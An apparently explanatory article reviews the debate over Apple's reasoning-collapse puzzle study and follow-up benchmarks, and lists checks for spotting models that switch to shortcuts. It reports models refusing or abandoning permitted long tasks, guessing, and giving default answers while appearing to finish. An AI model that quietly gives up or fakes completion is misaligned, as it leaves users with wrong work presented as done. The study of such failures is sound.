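All 25 attempts at each size used the same puzzle. An eight-disk tower always started on the first peg and had to end on the third, and the other puzzles also had one fixed layout per size. The study therefore measured whether results were stable across repeated runs, but not across different puzzles of the same size. Shojaee and colleagues also discarded answers in the wrong format before calculating accuracy. Some of their percentages, such as 18.2%, can't come from exactly 25 answers, so the number of graded answers evidently varied.

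### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Many readers took it for a serious rebuttal, but The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire."

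In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used this history to dismiss the rebuttal altogether. Shin (2025) had presented the rebuttal to a journal club as research from Anthropic, and published a correction after learning that it was not. Shin still thought it raised legitimate concerns about the Apple study.

Lawsen's reply was a joke, but it could still contain correct arguments, so each point needs checking. Its first estimate of the output length was wrong because it assumed that a model would write out the whole list of moves after every step. The text also gave 5 tokens per move, but the formulas used 10. Lawsen corrected both mistakes. The reply's claim that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution is mathematically true.

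Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, made several of the same criticisms in earnest, after rerunning the Tower of Hanoi test.

### Running out of room and giving up early

At Lawsen's corrected figure of about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 10,230 for ten and 81,910 for 13. A 13-disk solution therefore can't fit into 64,000 tokens. The first version of the study still included towers of 15 and 20 disks, and we can't learn anything about the models from their scores of zero at those sizes.

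Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all towers with more than 12 disks. Even 12 may be too many, because the prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. Writing the 12-disk list once in the reasoning and again in the answer would take about 81,900 tokens.

The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Shojaee and colleagues reply to critics in an appendix to the final version of the Apple paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They point out that accuracy starts to collapse at seven or eight disks, when the list of moves is still short, and that the first error comes long before the end of the list. If a model had only run out of room, its list would have been correct up to the point where it stopped.

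A model can also stop working through the puzzle while it still has tokens left. In Chan's rerun, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour changed at nine disks. It wrote that solving the puzzle by hand would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through the moves. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to attempt the list. Nine disks need only about 5,110 tokens, well within Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget, but the prompt in the Apple study didn't mention the budget.

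This would explain why the reasoning shrank. Chan sees the shorter reasoning as a sign of good judgment, since writing out thousands of moves by hand is tedious and error-prone. The explanation also weakens the argument from early errors. A list written without working through the moves would also contain early errors, and the first could easily come sooner with 12 disks than with ten. Early errors show that the model had room to write more moves, but not that it was working through the puzzle.

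### How much of the collapse giving up explains

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure how often models give up in this way. They gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each of nine sizes, from 2 to 12 disks. A language model acting as judge read each model's reasoning and counted statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The researchers call this behaviour *context anxiety*. They classified a failed attempt as "anxiety-driven" if its reasoning contained such a statement, and as "capability-driven" otherwise.

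The table shows the share of failures they classified as anxiety-driven, followed by accuracy at six of the nine sizes, all in percent.

| Model | Anxiety-driven failures | 5 disks | 6 disks | 7 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks | 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 98 | 92 | 74 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 95 | 85 | 60 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 96 | 88 | 66 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
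| o4-mini | 19.7 | 99 | 95 | 83 | 61 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 100 | 96 | 82 | 55 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 93 | 80 | 52 | 22 | 3 | 0 |

The judge checked for statements about length, not for abandoned attempts, so the first column doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 abandoned most of the puzzles they failed. A model can remark that a list will be long, write it out anyway and make an ordinary mistake. Some correct answers also included such statements, and these answers were about 54% longer than other correct ones.

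The judge was also unreliable. On a sample of 50 reasoning texts, it flagged 21% of those that people had judged free of such statements and missed 20% of those that contained them. Its agreement with people was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed with each other at only 0.48, so the category is hard to apply. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 10.7% is lower than the judge's 21% false-alarm rate, so the error rate must differ between models and no simple correction will work. The paper's main text describes the judge as a panel of models, but an appendix says that the main results came from a single model.

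Some of the statements were probably also true. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that each move in their format takes about 25 tokens in Claude's system. At that rate, a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 they allowed, but they describe all their problems as fitting within the limits.

Even if the classification were perfect, the table suggests that giving up is not the main cause of the collapse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest share of anxiety-driven failures and the lowest accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much smaller share than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its accuracy still fell from 96% at six disks to 16% at ten.

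Igbinedion and colleagues found that, for the same model and number of disks, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when the reasoning contained a statement about length. This is only a correlation. An attempt that is already going badly may be more likely both to contain such a statement and to fail.

They suggest that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. To test this, they showed each model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning had mentioned length, and about 19% too low when it hadn't. But the models made these estimates after finishing, so the estimates don't show what the models expected beforehand.

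The researchers came closer to testing the cause by training a small model, gpt-oss-20b, on reasoning from successful solutions that didn't mention length. They trained it only on towers with an even number of disks and tested it on odd ones. They also trained a second copy on all successful solutions, whether or not they mentioned length.

| | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety rate before training (%) | 5 | 28 | 63 |
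| Anxiety rate after filtered training (%) | 2 | 12 | 34 |
| Accuracy before training (%) | 96.7 | 76.7 | 3.3 |
| Accuracy after filtered training (%) | 96.7 | 83.3 | 6.7 |
| Accuracy after training on all successes (%) | 93.3 | 46.7 | 0 |

Training on the filtered solutions roughly halved the anxiety rate at seven disks, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. If giving up had caused most of the failures, halving it should have raised accuracy much more. The filtered training also used solutions from stronger models, so even the small gain may have come from better methods.

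The same model improved more on an unfamiliar task, finding the shortest path through a 5 × 5 grid, where its accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30%. But the copy trained on all successes reached 23.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the filtering.

### River Crossing without a solution

For River Crossing, the objection is correct. The Apple study used a boat with three places for six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. Some models may have recognised this, which would have been the right answer, and still scored zero.

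In their reply, Shojaee and colleagues say that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs because the boat then needs four places. This understates the problem, since the puzzle was unsolvable with the boat they used, but they did remove those sizes. They also note that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where an 11-crossing solution exists. The objection therefore invalidates the results from six pairs up, but not the collapse at three.

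The failure at three pairs needs another explanation. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Chan replies that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. He also observed that the models seemed to do much better when the prompt used the puzzle's traditional names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals," instead of referring to actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was correct even though the reasoning had never reached it.

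Chan, a critic of the Apple paper, says the best argument in its favour is that models' performance changes when the puzzle is renamed. This looks like recall of a published solution, since the rule is the same under every name and a model that had mastered it should do about equally well. The observation is informal and comes without numbers, but a tester could easily check it by running the same puzzle under several names.

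### All-or-nothing scoring

The Apple study marks an eight-disk solution as a failure if any of its 255 moves is wrong. Lawsen objects that this gives the same score to a model that can't solve the puzzle and one that stops because the answer is long. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move, but this helps only in part, because a carelessly written list also goes wrong early.

All-or-nothing scoring also turns a small error rate per step into a steep drop in the success rate as disks are added. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk attempts. If its accuracy per step stayed the same, it would solve about 3% with nine disks, and 25 attempts would often include no success. The drop to near zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model lost the rule at nine disks.

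Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of such errors, the randomness in how models choose each token. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes it choose the most likely token each time. Accuracy still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it collapsed one disk earlier.

This test is weaker than it appears. It uses one fixed puzzle per size, and runs at temperature zero should be nearly identical, so 25 of them provide little more information than one. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44.1% of four-block attempts with normal sampling and didn't collapse until 30 blocks, but at temperature zero it "collapsed" at four. The simplest explanation is that its most probable answer to that one puzzle was wrong. Temperature zero also doesn't remove errors inside the network, which can make a wrong token the most probable one.

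### Long solutions and hard problems

Shojaee and colleagues found it puzzling that models could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Lawsen and Chan both reply that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since River Crossing requires a search and the Tower of Hanoi does not.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move solution has a far smaller search space than a 255-move one. But a model that knows the Hanoi procedure doesn't need to search for the solution. Their stronger reply is that they use size to track a model within one puzzle, not to compare different puzzles. The collapse within each puzzle remains, however different puzzles are compared.

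Blocks World had a different problem. Lawsen quotes its original prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves," but the grader accepted any correct sequence. For large Blocks World puzzles, specialised methods quickly find a reasonably short solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding the shortest. A model that followed the instruction could have spent much of its reasoning on a requirement that didn't affect the grade. The revised Apple paper drops the word "minimum" from the prompt.

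### Does writing a program show mastery?

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens each. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

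Chan argues that a model understands the puzzle if it can write the program and explain the method. He would write a script himself rather than list 1,023 moves by hand, and nobody would conclude that he can't reason. On this view, the Apple study found a limit on carrying out long procedures in text, which is much narrower than a failure of general reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training text, so reproducing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare the critics to a student who complains about solving an integral by hand in an exam when software can do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method.

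The objection about memorised programs is serious for the 15-disk test. The same short program solves the puzzle for three disks and for 15, with only one number changed, so asking for 15 disks doesn't make the task harder. A model that has memorised the program will succeed at every size. The result is evidence that these models could state the rule, but not that they could work it out or adapt it.

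The test would be more informative if disks could not move directly between the first and third pegs. The shortest solution would then take 3^*n* − 1 moves, and the standard program would make an illegal move within its first two moves, so a model would have to write a different program. This variant is also well known, so a rule invented for the test would be better still.

The exam comparison has a weakness too. A student who writes a correct general procedure for an integral has shown a good understanding of the method, even if software does the arithmetic. Shojaee and colleagues also ask how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. Models can evidently write working code without being able to carry out the steps reliably themselves. In the hidden-circuit test described earlier, models that scored near chance without tools did very well once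 they could write and run programs.

A program that a model writes to solve the Tower of Hanoi at every size can show that the model has mastered the rule, if the model has a way to run the program and didn't just copy it from memory. The program doesn't show that the model can reliably apply the rule by writing out each step.

The same distinction helps explain why the models did no better when given the algorithm. If they had already learned it, as Chan suggests, giving it to them would not make them any better at carrying it out.

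Shojaee and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating the experiment with the checkers puzzle, whose solution is less familiar. Accuracy again did not improve, which they took as evidence of a general weakness in following steps. But the algorithm they supplied for this puzzle requires trying every possible move and backing up after a dead end, so the model still has to search for the solution. A fairer test would supply a procedure that determines every move.

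### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of sweep to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Each puzzle had levels of increasing difficulty, six or more in some cases, and a program checked the answers.

In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the two disputed puzzles, all six models solved the first two levels, but all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed completely at the fourth. In River Crossing, the other disputed puzzle, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable throughout, while the other models often failed from the second level on. The River Crossing task used the traditional jealous-husbands version, so familiarity may have helped.

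No model was best at everything. GPT-5 Pro solved Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic problem, up to level 6, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at that level. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any Sudoku puzzles, and neither got past the first level. Across all tasks, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%.

Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics. They reason that accuracy should decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and collapse abruptly if it uses heuristics. Their own formula, the constant-step-accuracy baseline from the previous section, contradicts this reasoning because it predicts a sharp fall in the Tower of Hanoi, as they note.

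They also place the collapse threshold at the point where accuracy falls fastest. Even a gentle decline has such a point, so finding one doesn't show that accuracy collapsed. Its position depends on how the tester spaces the complexity levels.

In their results, they also use "collapse" for any answer that the program can't read or that the model doesn't finish within its budget. They set the budget high enough for the easier levels and did not raise it for the harder ones. Some of these collapses may therefore be formatting errors, refusals or answers that exceeded the budget, which is the same confusion that started the dispute over the Apple study.

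Their checkers grader is also too lenient. The puzzle allows a checker to jump only over one of the opposite colour, but the published grader tests only that the middle square isn't empty, so it would accept some illegal jumps.

All six models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results don't show the limits of today's models. They do show that different models reach their limits on different puzzles, so it is risky to generalize about reasoning from the Tower of Hanoi alone.

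### Checks to add to a sweep

1. **Read the failed answers at every level.** Count wrong moves, refusals, unfinished answers and formatting errors separately, and report how many answers the format filter removed.
2. **Tell the model its output budget.** Ask for the complete list even if it is long, and see whether the collapse moves.
3. **Count tokens with the model's own system.** Include any copy of the solution that the prompt requires in the reasoning.
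4. **Use many different puzzles at each size.** For the Tower of Hanoi, start from random legal positions and group the puzzles by the length of their shortest solution.
5. **Change the puzzle's name and labels.** A large change in accuracy suggests recall of a familiar version.
6. **Make the prompt and the grader agree.** If any correct solution earns full marks, don't ask for the shortest one. Test the grader on illegal moves as well as legal ones.
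7. **Check any algorithm in the prompt.** Run it by hand on a small puzzle to make sure that it determines every move.
8. **Test programs on a modified rule.** Run each program at several sizes, including sizes that the prompt did not mention.

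## Evidence that models switch to shortcuts as tasks grow

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse without a shortcut, because of slips, abandoned attempts or faults in the test. To show that a model has switched to a shortcut, a tester needs evidence of the shortcut itself, which can come from the wrong answers, the features that affect the answers, or the written reasoning.

### What a shortcut leaves behind

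Wrong answers are the best evidence of a shortcut if the tester can guess what the shortcut is. The carry shortcut from the addition example produces a predictable error, so a model that keeps making that error and few others is almost certainly using it. Other shortcuts produce different errors, such as a suspiciously round number from a model that has lost count.

A tester who can't guess the exact shortcut can change something the rule ignores, such as the names in a puzzle, and see whether accuracy changes. The model's written reasoning may also show it working through the procedure on small problems and relying on a general impression on large ones. This evidence is the most direct but also the easiest to misread, because the written reasoning may not match the computation behind the answer.

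Any sign of a shortcut should get stronger as the problems grow. If it is just as strong on small problems, the model was using the shortcut all along and didn't switch.

Larger tasks can push a model toward a better method as well as a worse one, so a change of method isn't enough by itself to show that a model has switched to a shortcut. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) used keywords to count how often three open-weight models changed strategy while reasoning. All three did so more often on harder problems. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest rate and solved the most problems, went from 1.45 changes per 1,000 tokens at the easiest level to 3.41 at the hardest. In *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), a model used a series of trials to choose between hypotheses. As the number of hypotheses grew, it relied more often on eliminating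 candidates, the more demanding of its two strategies.

### Deciding whether a string fits a grammar

Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), looked for a switch in a task where the correct method is well understood. The model receives a grammar, which is a list of replacement rules, and a string of symbols. It must say whether the grammar can produce the string. A very small grammar might have these rules:

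- S → P Q
- P → R T
- Q → c
- R → a
- T → b

Starting from S, these rules can produce only the string a b c, so the answer is yes for a b c and no for b a c. With hundreds of rules, a string can be split in many ways, and the solver has to search for one that works.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 branching rules (rules like S → P Q) and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. They tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. With yes and no cases weighted equally, so that guessing scores 50%, o3 averaged 70%, GPT-4.1 mini 63% and o4-mini 59%. The other five averaged between 48% and 54%.

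These averages combine good results on small problems with failure on large ones. Accuracy fell fastest somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. O3's accuracy fell by roughly 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of branching rules. Every model was at or below chance on the largest grammars.

GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered yes more often as strings got longer, and they answered yes to nearly every string of 50 symbols. The larger GPT-4.1 answered no to most strings of any length, so its bias is a default answer that doesn't depend on length.

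In their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models often worked out a full derivation for short strings, but for longer ones they increasingly argued from surface features, such as the string's length or how many rules could produce a particular symbol. Such arguments sometimes reached the right answer by luck. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly rejected one string because it didn't contain the symbol t27, which wasn't in the grammar.

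To measure the change, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 label each answer as a derivation, a heuristic or a program. The share of derivations peaked on very short strings and then dropped quickly. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' majority label on 83% of the 62 answers they had labelled themselves. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 90%. The 83% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 62 answers to choose GPT-5 over o4-mini, which agreed 68% of the time.

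If this error rate is the same for all strings, it is too low to explain the whole shift. A judge that was wrong 17% of the time at every length would make a complete switch look smaller, with the share of derivations falling from 83% to 17% instead of from 100% to 0%. But if the judge errs more often on long strings, its errors could create part of the shift, and Petty and colleagues don't report agreement by length. The heuristic label is also broad, because the judge had instructions to count an answer as a derivation only if it contained no guesswork. A model that did half the search properly and then guessed would count as using a heuristic.

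Token counts provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge. Standard methods for this task require work that grows with the cube of the string's length, so a model that writes out the search should write much more for longer strings. But the amount of reasoning peaked at string lengths of around 4 to 12 symbols, depending on the model, and then declined. In the GPT-4.1 models, this happened at about the same length at which they moved away from derivations.

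OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token use followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models also started guessing, which they call "quiet quitting." The inference is reasonable but indirect. A model can reject some long strings quickly, for example when no derivation can begin with the first symbol, so low token use doesn't always mean a model is guessing. But if the models had reliably found such quick proofs, their accuracy would not have fallen so far.

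Petty and colleagues think the written reasoning is unlikely to misreport what the models did, because nothing in the prompt encouraged a misleading explanation. The models might have parsed the strings internally without writing the steps down, but that is hard to reconcile with accuracy near chance. Long context is an unlikely cause, since the grammars had at most several hundred rules and took up little of the models' capacity. The output limit is a concern for the three smallest models, which had only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but the OpenAI models had no set limit.

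The GPT-4.1 models could describe a valid method and sometimes carry it out, but they stopped using it as the strings grew longer. The best explanation is that applying the rule took too much work. RELIC is therefore good evidence that models turn to shortcuts, but it doesn't show that they lack the rule.

### Sentences inside sentences

Another study tested a shortcut that people might also use, which is to rely on what usually happens in the world. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed," a reader can work out who did what from the grammar or from knowing that dogs chase cats. "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same structure, but relying on what usually happens gives the wrong answer.

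Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 sentences with one to six clauses nested inside one another, half plausible and half implausible. They tested DeepSeek, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning, on six kinds of question about each noun.

Without reasoning, accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was similar for plausible and implausible sentences at the first two levels. From level 3 on, the models did better on the plausible ones, and by level 6 the gap was just over 9 percentage points. The gap was much larger for the easiest questions, such as "What did the dog do?" and "Who chased the cat?" The table shows Claude's accuracy on these, in percent.

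| Level | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Gap | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 3.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 99.5 | 93.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 17.2 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 34.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 32.9 | 99.5 | 93.1 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 2.7 |

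Without reasoning, Claude's accuracy on plausible sentences held at around 80%, but the implausible sentences show that much of this accuracy depended on familiar associations. A tester who used only plausible sentences might have concluded that Claude had mastered the rule.

The effect of plausibility depends on the type of question, which supports this reading. Across the three models, accuracy on "What did X do?" was 79% for plausible sentences and 51% for implausible ones. When the question identified X only by its role, as in "What did the entity that was chased do?", the gap was just 1.8 points. Models can't guess the answer from a noun's typical action if the question doesn't name the noun.

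Madhusudan and colleagues also found a gap in the opposite direction on questions about the consequences of a noun's involvement, where models scored 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones. The researchers suggest that familiar associations misled the models, but the questions may be part of the problem. The expected answer is sometimes "none," and Claude got fewer than half of the hard questions about plausible sentences right even at level 1, where it was almost perfect on the easy ones.

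The gap may also widen because the plausible and implausible sentences use different words, even though they share a structure. The implausible ones contain odd multi-word verbs such as "pedaled past" and "blared the siren at." At level 6, a reader has to separate seven verbs in a row, which is harder when some are several words long. The researchers also checked the automatic grading by hand for all the plausible sentences but don't describe the same full check for the implausible ones. Using the same nouns and verbs in both versions would be a cleaner test, but they say finding enough suitable verbs was too hard.

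With reasoning, Claude's accuracy on easy questions about implausible sentences at level 6 rose from 43% to 92%. Claude could evidently use the grammar when it had room to write, and fell back on the shortcut when it didn't. But on medium-difficulty questions, which included counting nouns, reasoning widened the level 6 gap between plausible and implausible sentences from almost nothing to 13 points. In some of the written reasoning, models found the right count and then abandoned it. Claude's pattern doesn't hold for all models, since Gemini and DeepSeek gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

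### People fail on nested sentences too

Madhusudan and colleagues gave a few of the sentences to 24 volunteers. The volunteers correctly answered 83% of the questions about plausible sentences at level 1, 67% at level 2, 39% at level 3 and 72% at level 4.

Few linguists would take the drop from 83% to 39% as evidence that these volunteers don't know English grammar. On Chomsky's account, it is a failure of performance, not competence. The recovery at level 4 supports this reading, because people who had lost the rule at level 3 could not have got it back at level 4. Likewise, a drop in a model's accuracy at a similar depth doesn't by itself show that the model lacks the rule.

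The human figures are too rough to support finer conclusions. Each is based on 18 answers, from three people answering six questions about a single sentence. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 20% to 61% for the 39% figure and about 49% to 87% for the 72% figure. The sentence chosen for level 3 may simply have been a hard one.

For the same reason, the data can't support the researchers' contrast between models, which rely more on plausibility as depth increases, and people, who show no steady pattern. Plausibility helped people at levels 2 and 4, hurt them at level 3 and made no difference at level 1, but this pattern could easily be due to chance. Psychologists have also found that people often settle for a "good enough" interpretation of a sentence based partly on what makes sense. A larger study might find the same widening gap in people. If so, the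 gap would show that a solver uses a shortcut when the task gets harder, but not that it lacks the rule.

### Answering "no" to every deep question

Newer models also fall back on simple answers. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave eight models descriptions of scientific papers and their references, mixed with unrelated text. In one task, the model had to say whether a path of citations, followed in either direction, connected two papers. The complexity parameter was the number of papers on the path. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50%.

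| Model | 4 papers | 8 papers | 16 papers | 32 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 96 | 58 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 68 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 82 | 68 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 100 | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94 | 71 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 94 | 61 | 50 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 88 | 57 | 50 | 56 |

Each figure comes from only 28 to 43 questions. At 16 and 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models answered "no" to almost everything. Answering "no" to all 43 questions at the last level would score 51%. Two of the Gemini models also leaned toward "no," while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to say "yes."

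A search that stops too soon would produce the same "no" answers as a shortcut. A solver that follows citations for a few steps and answers "no" if it hasn't found the target will be right about every paper that can't be reached and wrong about every reachable paper beyond its limit. In a separate set of 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5 35B got every "no" case right but only 32% and 28% of the "yes" cases. The paths in this set were equally likely to have 4, 8, 16 or 32 papers, so a search that found all the four-paper paths and no longer ones would get about 25% of the "yes" cases right, which is close to both models' scores.

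Tran and Saparov then ran an experiment to distinguish stopping a search early from being unable to search. In a multiple-choice version of the task, the model had to pick the one reachable paper out of four. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% and Qwen3.5 35B scored 72%. The researchers then added a fifth option, which said that none of the papers was reachable, and changed nothing else. This option was always wrong, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 85 of 100 cases and Qwen3.5 35B in 84, and their accuracy fell to 14% and 15%. Their responses were also about half as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

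The citations, the path and the surrounding text were the same in both versions, so none of these can explain the drop. The two models evidently stopped searching sooner once an easier answer was available. The original scores may reflect more than search, though. The researchers note that a model could guess from how closely related two papers seem, and this helps more when one of the options has to be right.

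Prompt length explains little of the decline with depth, because the prompts were about equally long at every depth. Extending them from 200,000 to as many as 922,000 tokens made no significant difference for the two models tested. But even the shortest prompts were very long, so their length may still have made every step harder.

Low reasoning effort is a more serious alternative explanation, because Tran and Saparov ran the main tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy over all tasks rose from 38% to 48%. It answered ten more questions correctly, still got right every question it had before, and wrote eight times as many tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5 35B didn't reliably improve. These results pool all tasks and depths, so they don't show whether the collapse on deep yes-or-no questions moved to longer paths. Testing those questions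 across path lengths at every effort setting would show whether it did.

In a third task, the models had to count all the papers reachable from a starting point. Four of the eight never gave a correct count, and the weaker models reported far too few papers. A search that stops early would produce an undercount, but so would one that overlooks papers along the way.

### Lost edges in a network

Overlooked connections explain many failures in the path-finding study by Rameshkumar and colleagues. They read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 problems where it had wrongly reported that there was no path, all on networks with lookaheads of at least 300. In 15 cases, the model missed a necessary connection partway along, and in the other five it missed one of the connections from the starting point. It then searched the wrong branch correctly and reached a conclusion that followed from what it found.

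These errors look like slips in applying a correct method. Another 20 cases, where the model gave a wrong path, are less clear. In 16 of them it invented a connection, which could be a slip or an attempt to force an answer. The researchers chose only failures on very large networks, so the sample doesn't show how the kinds of error change with size.

The researchers also removed the need to search by using *chain graphs*, in which every point leads to only one other and the model only has to follow the connections to the end. Models did better on these than on branching networks but still failed on long chains. However, all the models were almost perfect when the researchers listed the connections in the order of travel.

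Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were limited by their reasoning, not their token budget. The budget does seem to be ruled out, since the answer is equally long in both versions and the reasoning models rarely reached their limits. But the models could write out a long path and were bad at finding the next connection in a shuffled list. That is a problem with looking things up in a long text, and it doesn't show that they had lost the rule. Solving the ordered version doesn't show that a model knows the rule either, because it can do so by copying the list.

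Guessing was easier to detect when the same networks were rewritten as logic problems. The connections became facts such as "If someone is movo, they are retil," and the model had to name only the next step in a proof. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64, then settled at about one half when there were two possible first steps and about one quarter when there were four. A solver that found the possible steps and picked one at random would score the same. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on this task but wrote fewer than ten tokens on average, so its steady accuracy is weak evidence of reasoning.

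Measurements of real networks and proofs suggest how often such failures would matter in practice. In a large network of facts from Wikidata, and in a pooled set of 24 other networks, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile. Accuracy on path-finding dropped at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, so these 2025 models could handle nearly all such cases. The models may fail more often on proofs. In the NaturalProofs collection, the median proof has 16 lines and a quarter have more than 32, about where accuracy on the logic problems collapsed. But the number of lines is only a rough substitute for lookahead, because many lines follow from the previous one without any search.

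The researchers suggest that models fail beyond the complexity common in their training. The percentiles are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because they describe public datasets, not the text the companies used to train these models.

### Which signs tell the explanations apart

The table compares the results a tester should expect on large problems under three explanations. In the third, the model starts with the correct method but stops before finishing and gives a default answer.

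| Test | Shortcut from the start | Random slips | Correct method, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare problems of equal size on which the shortcut is right and wrong | Large gap | No gap | Gap only if the default favours one set |
| Repeat a failed problem | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Usually the same default answer |
| Remove the default answer | Little change | Little change | Often a large gain |
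| Ask for the full method and allow more reasoning | Little change | Some gain if the model checks its work | Large gain |

The first test is the best at distinguishing a switch to shortcuts from other causes of error, especially if the tester predicts the exact wrong answers. Slips and long context can lower accuracy on any problem, but there is no reason to expect them to produce one particular mistake. None of the four studies reports this comparison, though it would be easy to make with the nested sentences. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail," the correct answer to "What did the mailman do?" is that he seated the waiter. A model that relies on association should say that he delivered mail. If the share of errors that match such predictions grew with depth, it would be strong evidence of a switch, and much harder to attribute to odd verbs than a gap in accuracy.

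Adding or removing a shortcut is the next best test, because it changes the model's behaviour without changing the problem. It shows whether the model stopped early, but not whether it would have succeeded if it had continued. Letting the model reason for longer or use a code interpreter can show that.

Shrinking token use is weaker evidence because the model may have found a quicker proof, but it is easy to measure, even when the reasoning is hidden. Labels from a judge model are useful for finding a suspected shortcut, which the tester can then check against the wrong answers. A strong preference for "yes" or "no" explains why accuracy settles at 50%, but it is the least specific sign because either a shortcut or an unfinished search can cause it.

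## A full example: counting symbols until the model fails

A model that gives a wrong answer about a grammar or a citation network may have made a mistake while reading, searching or looking something up. Counting identical symbols avoids most of these sources of error, because the model only has to add one for each symbol and report the total.

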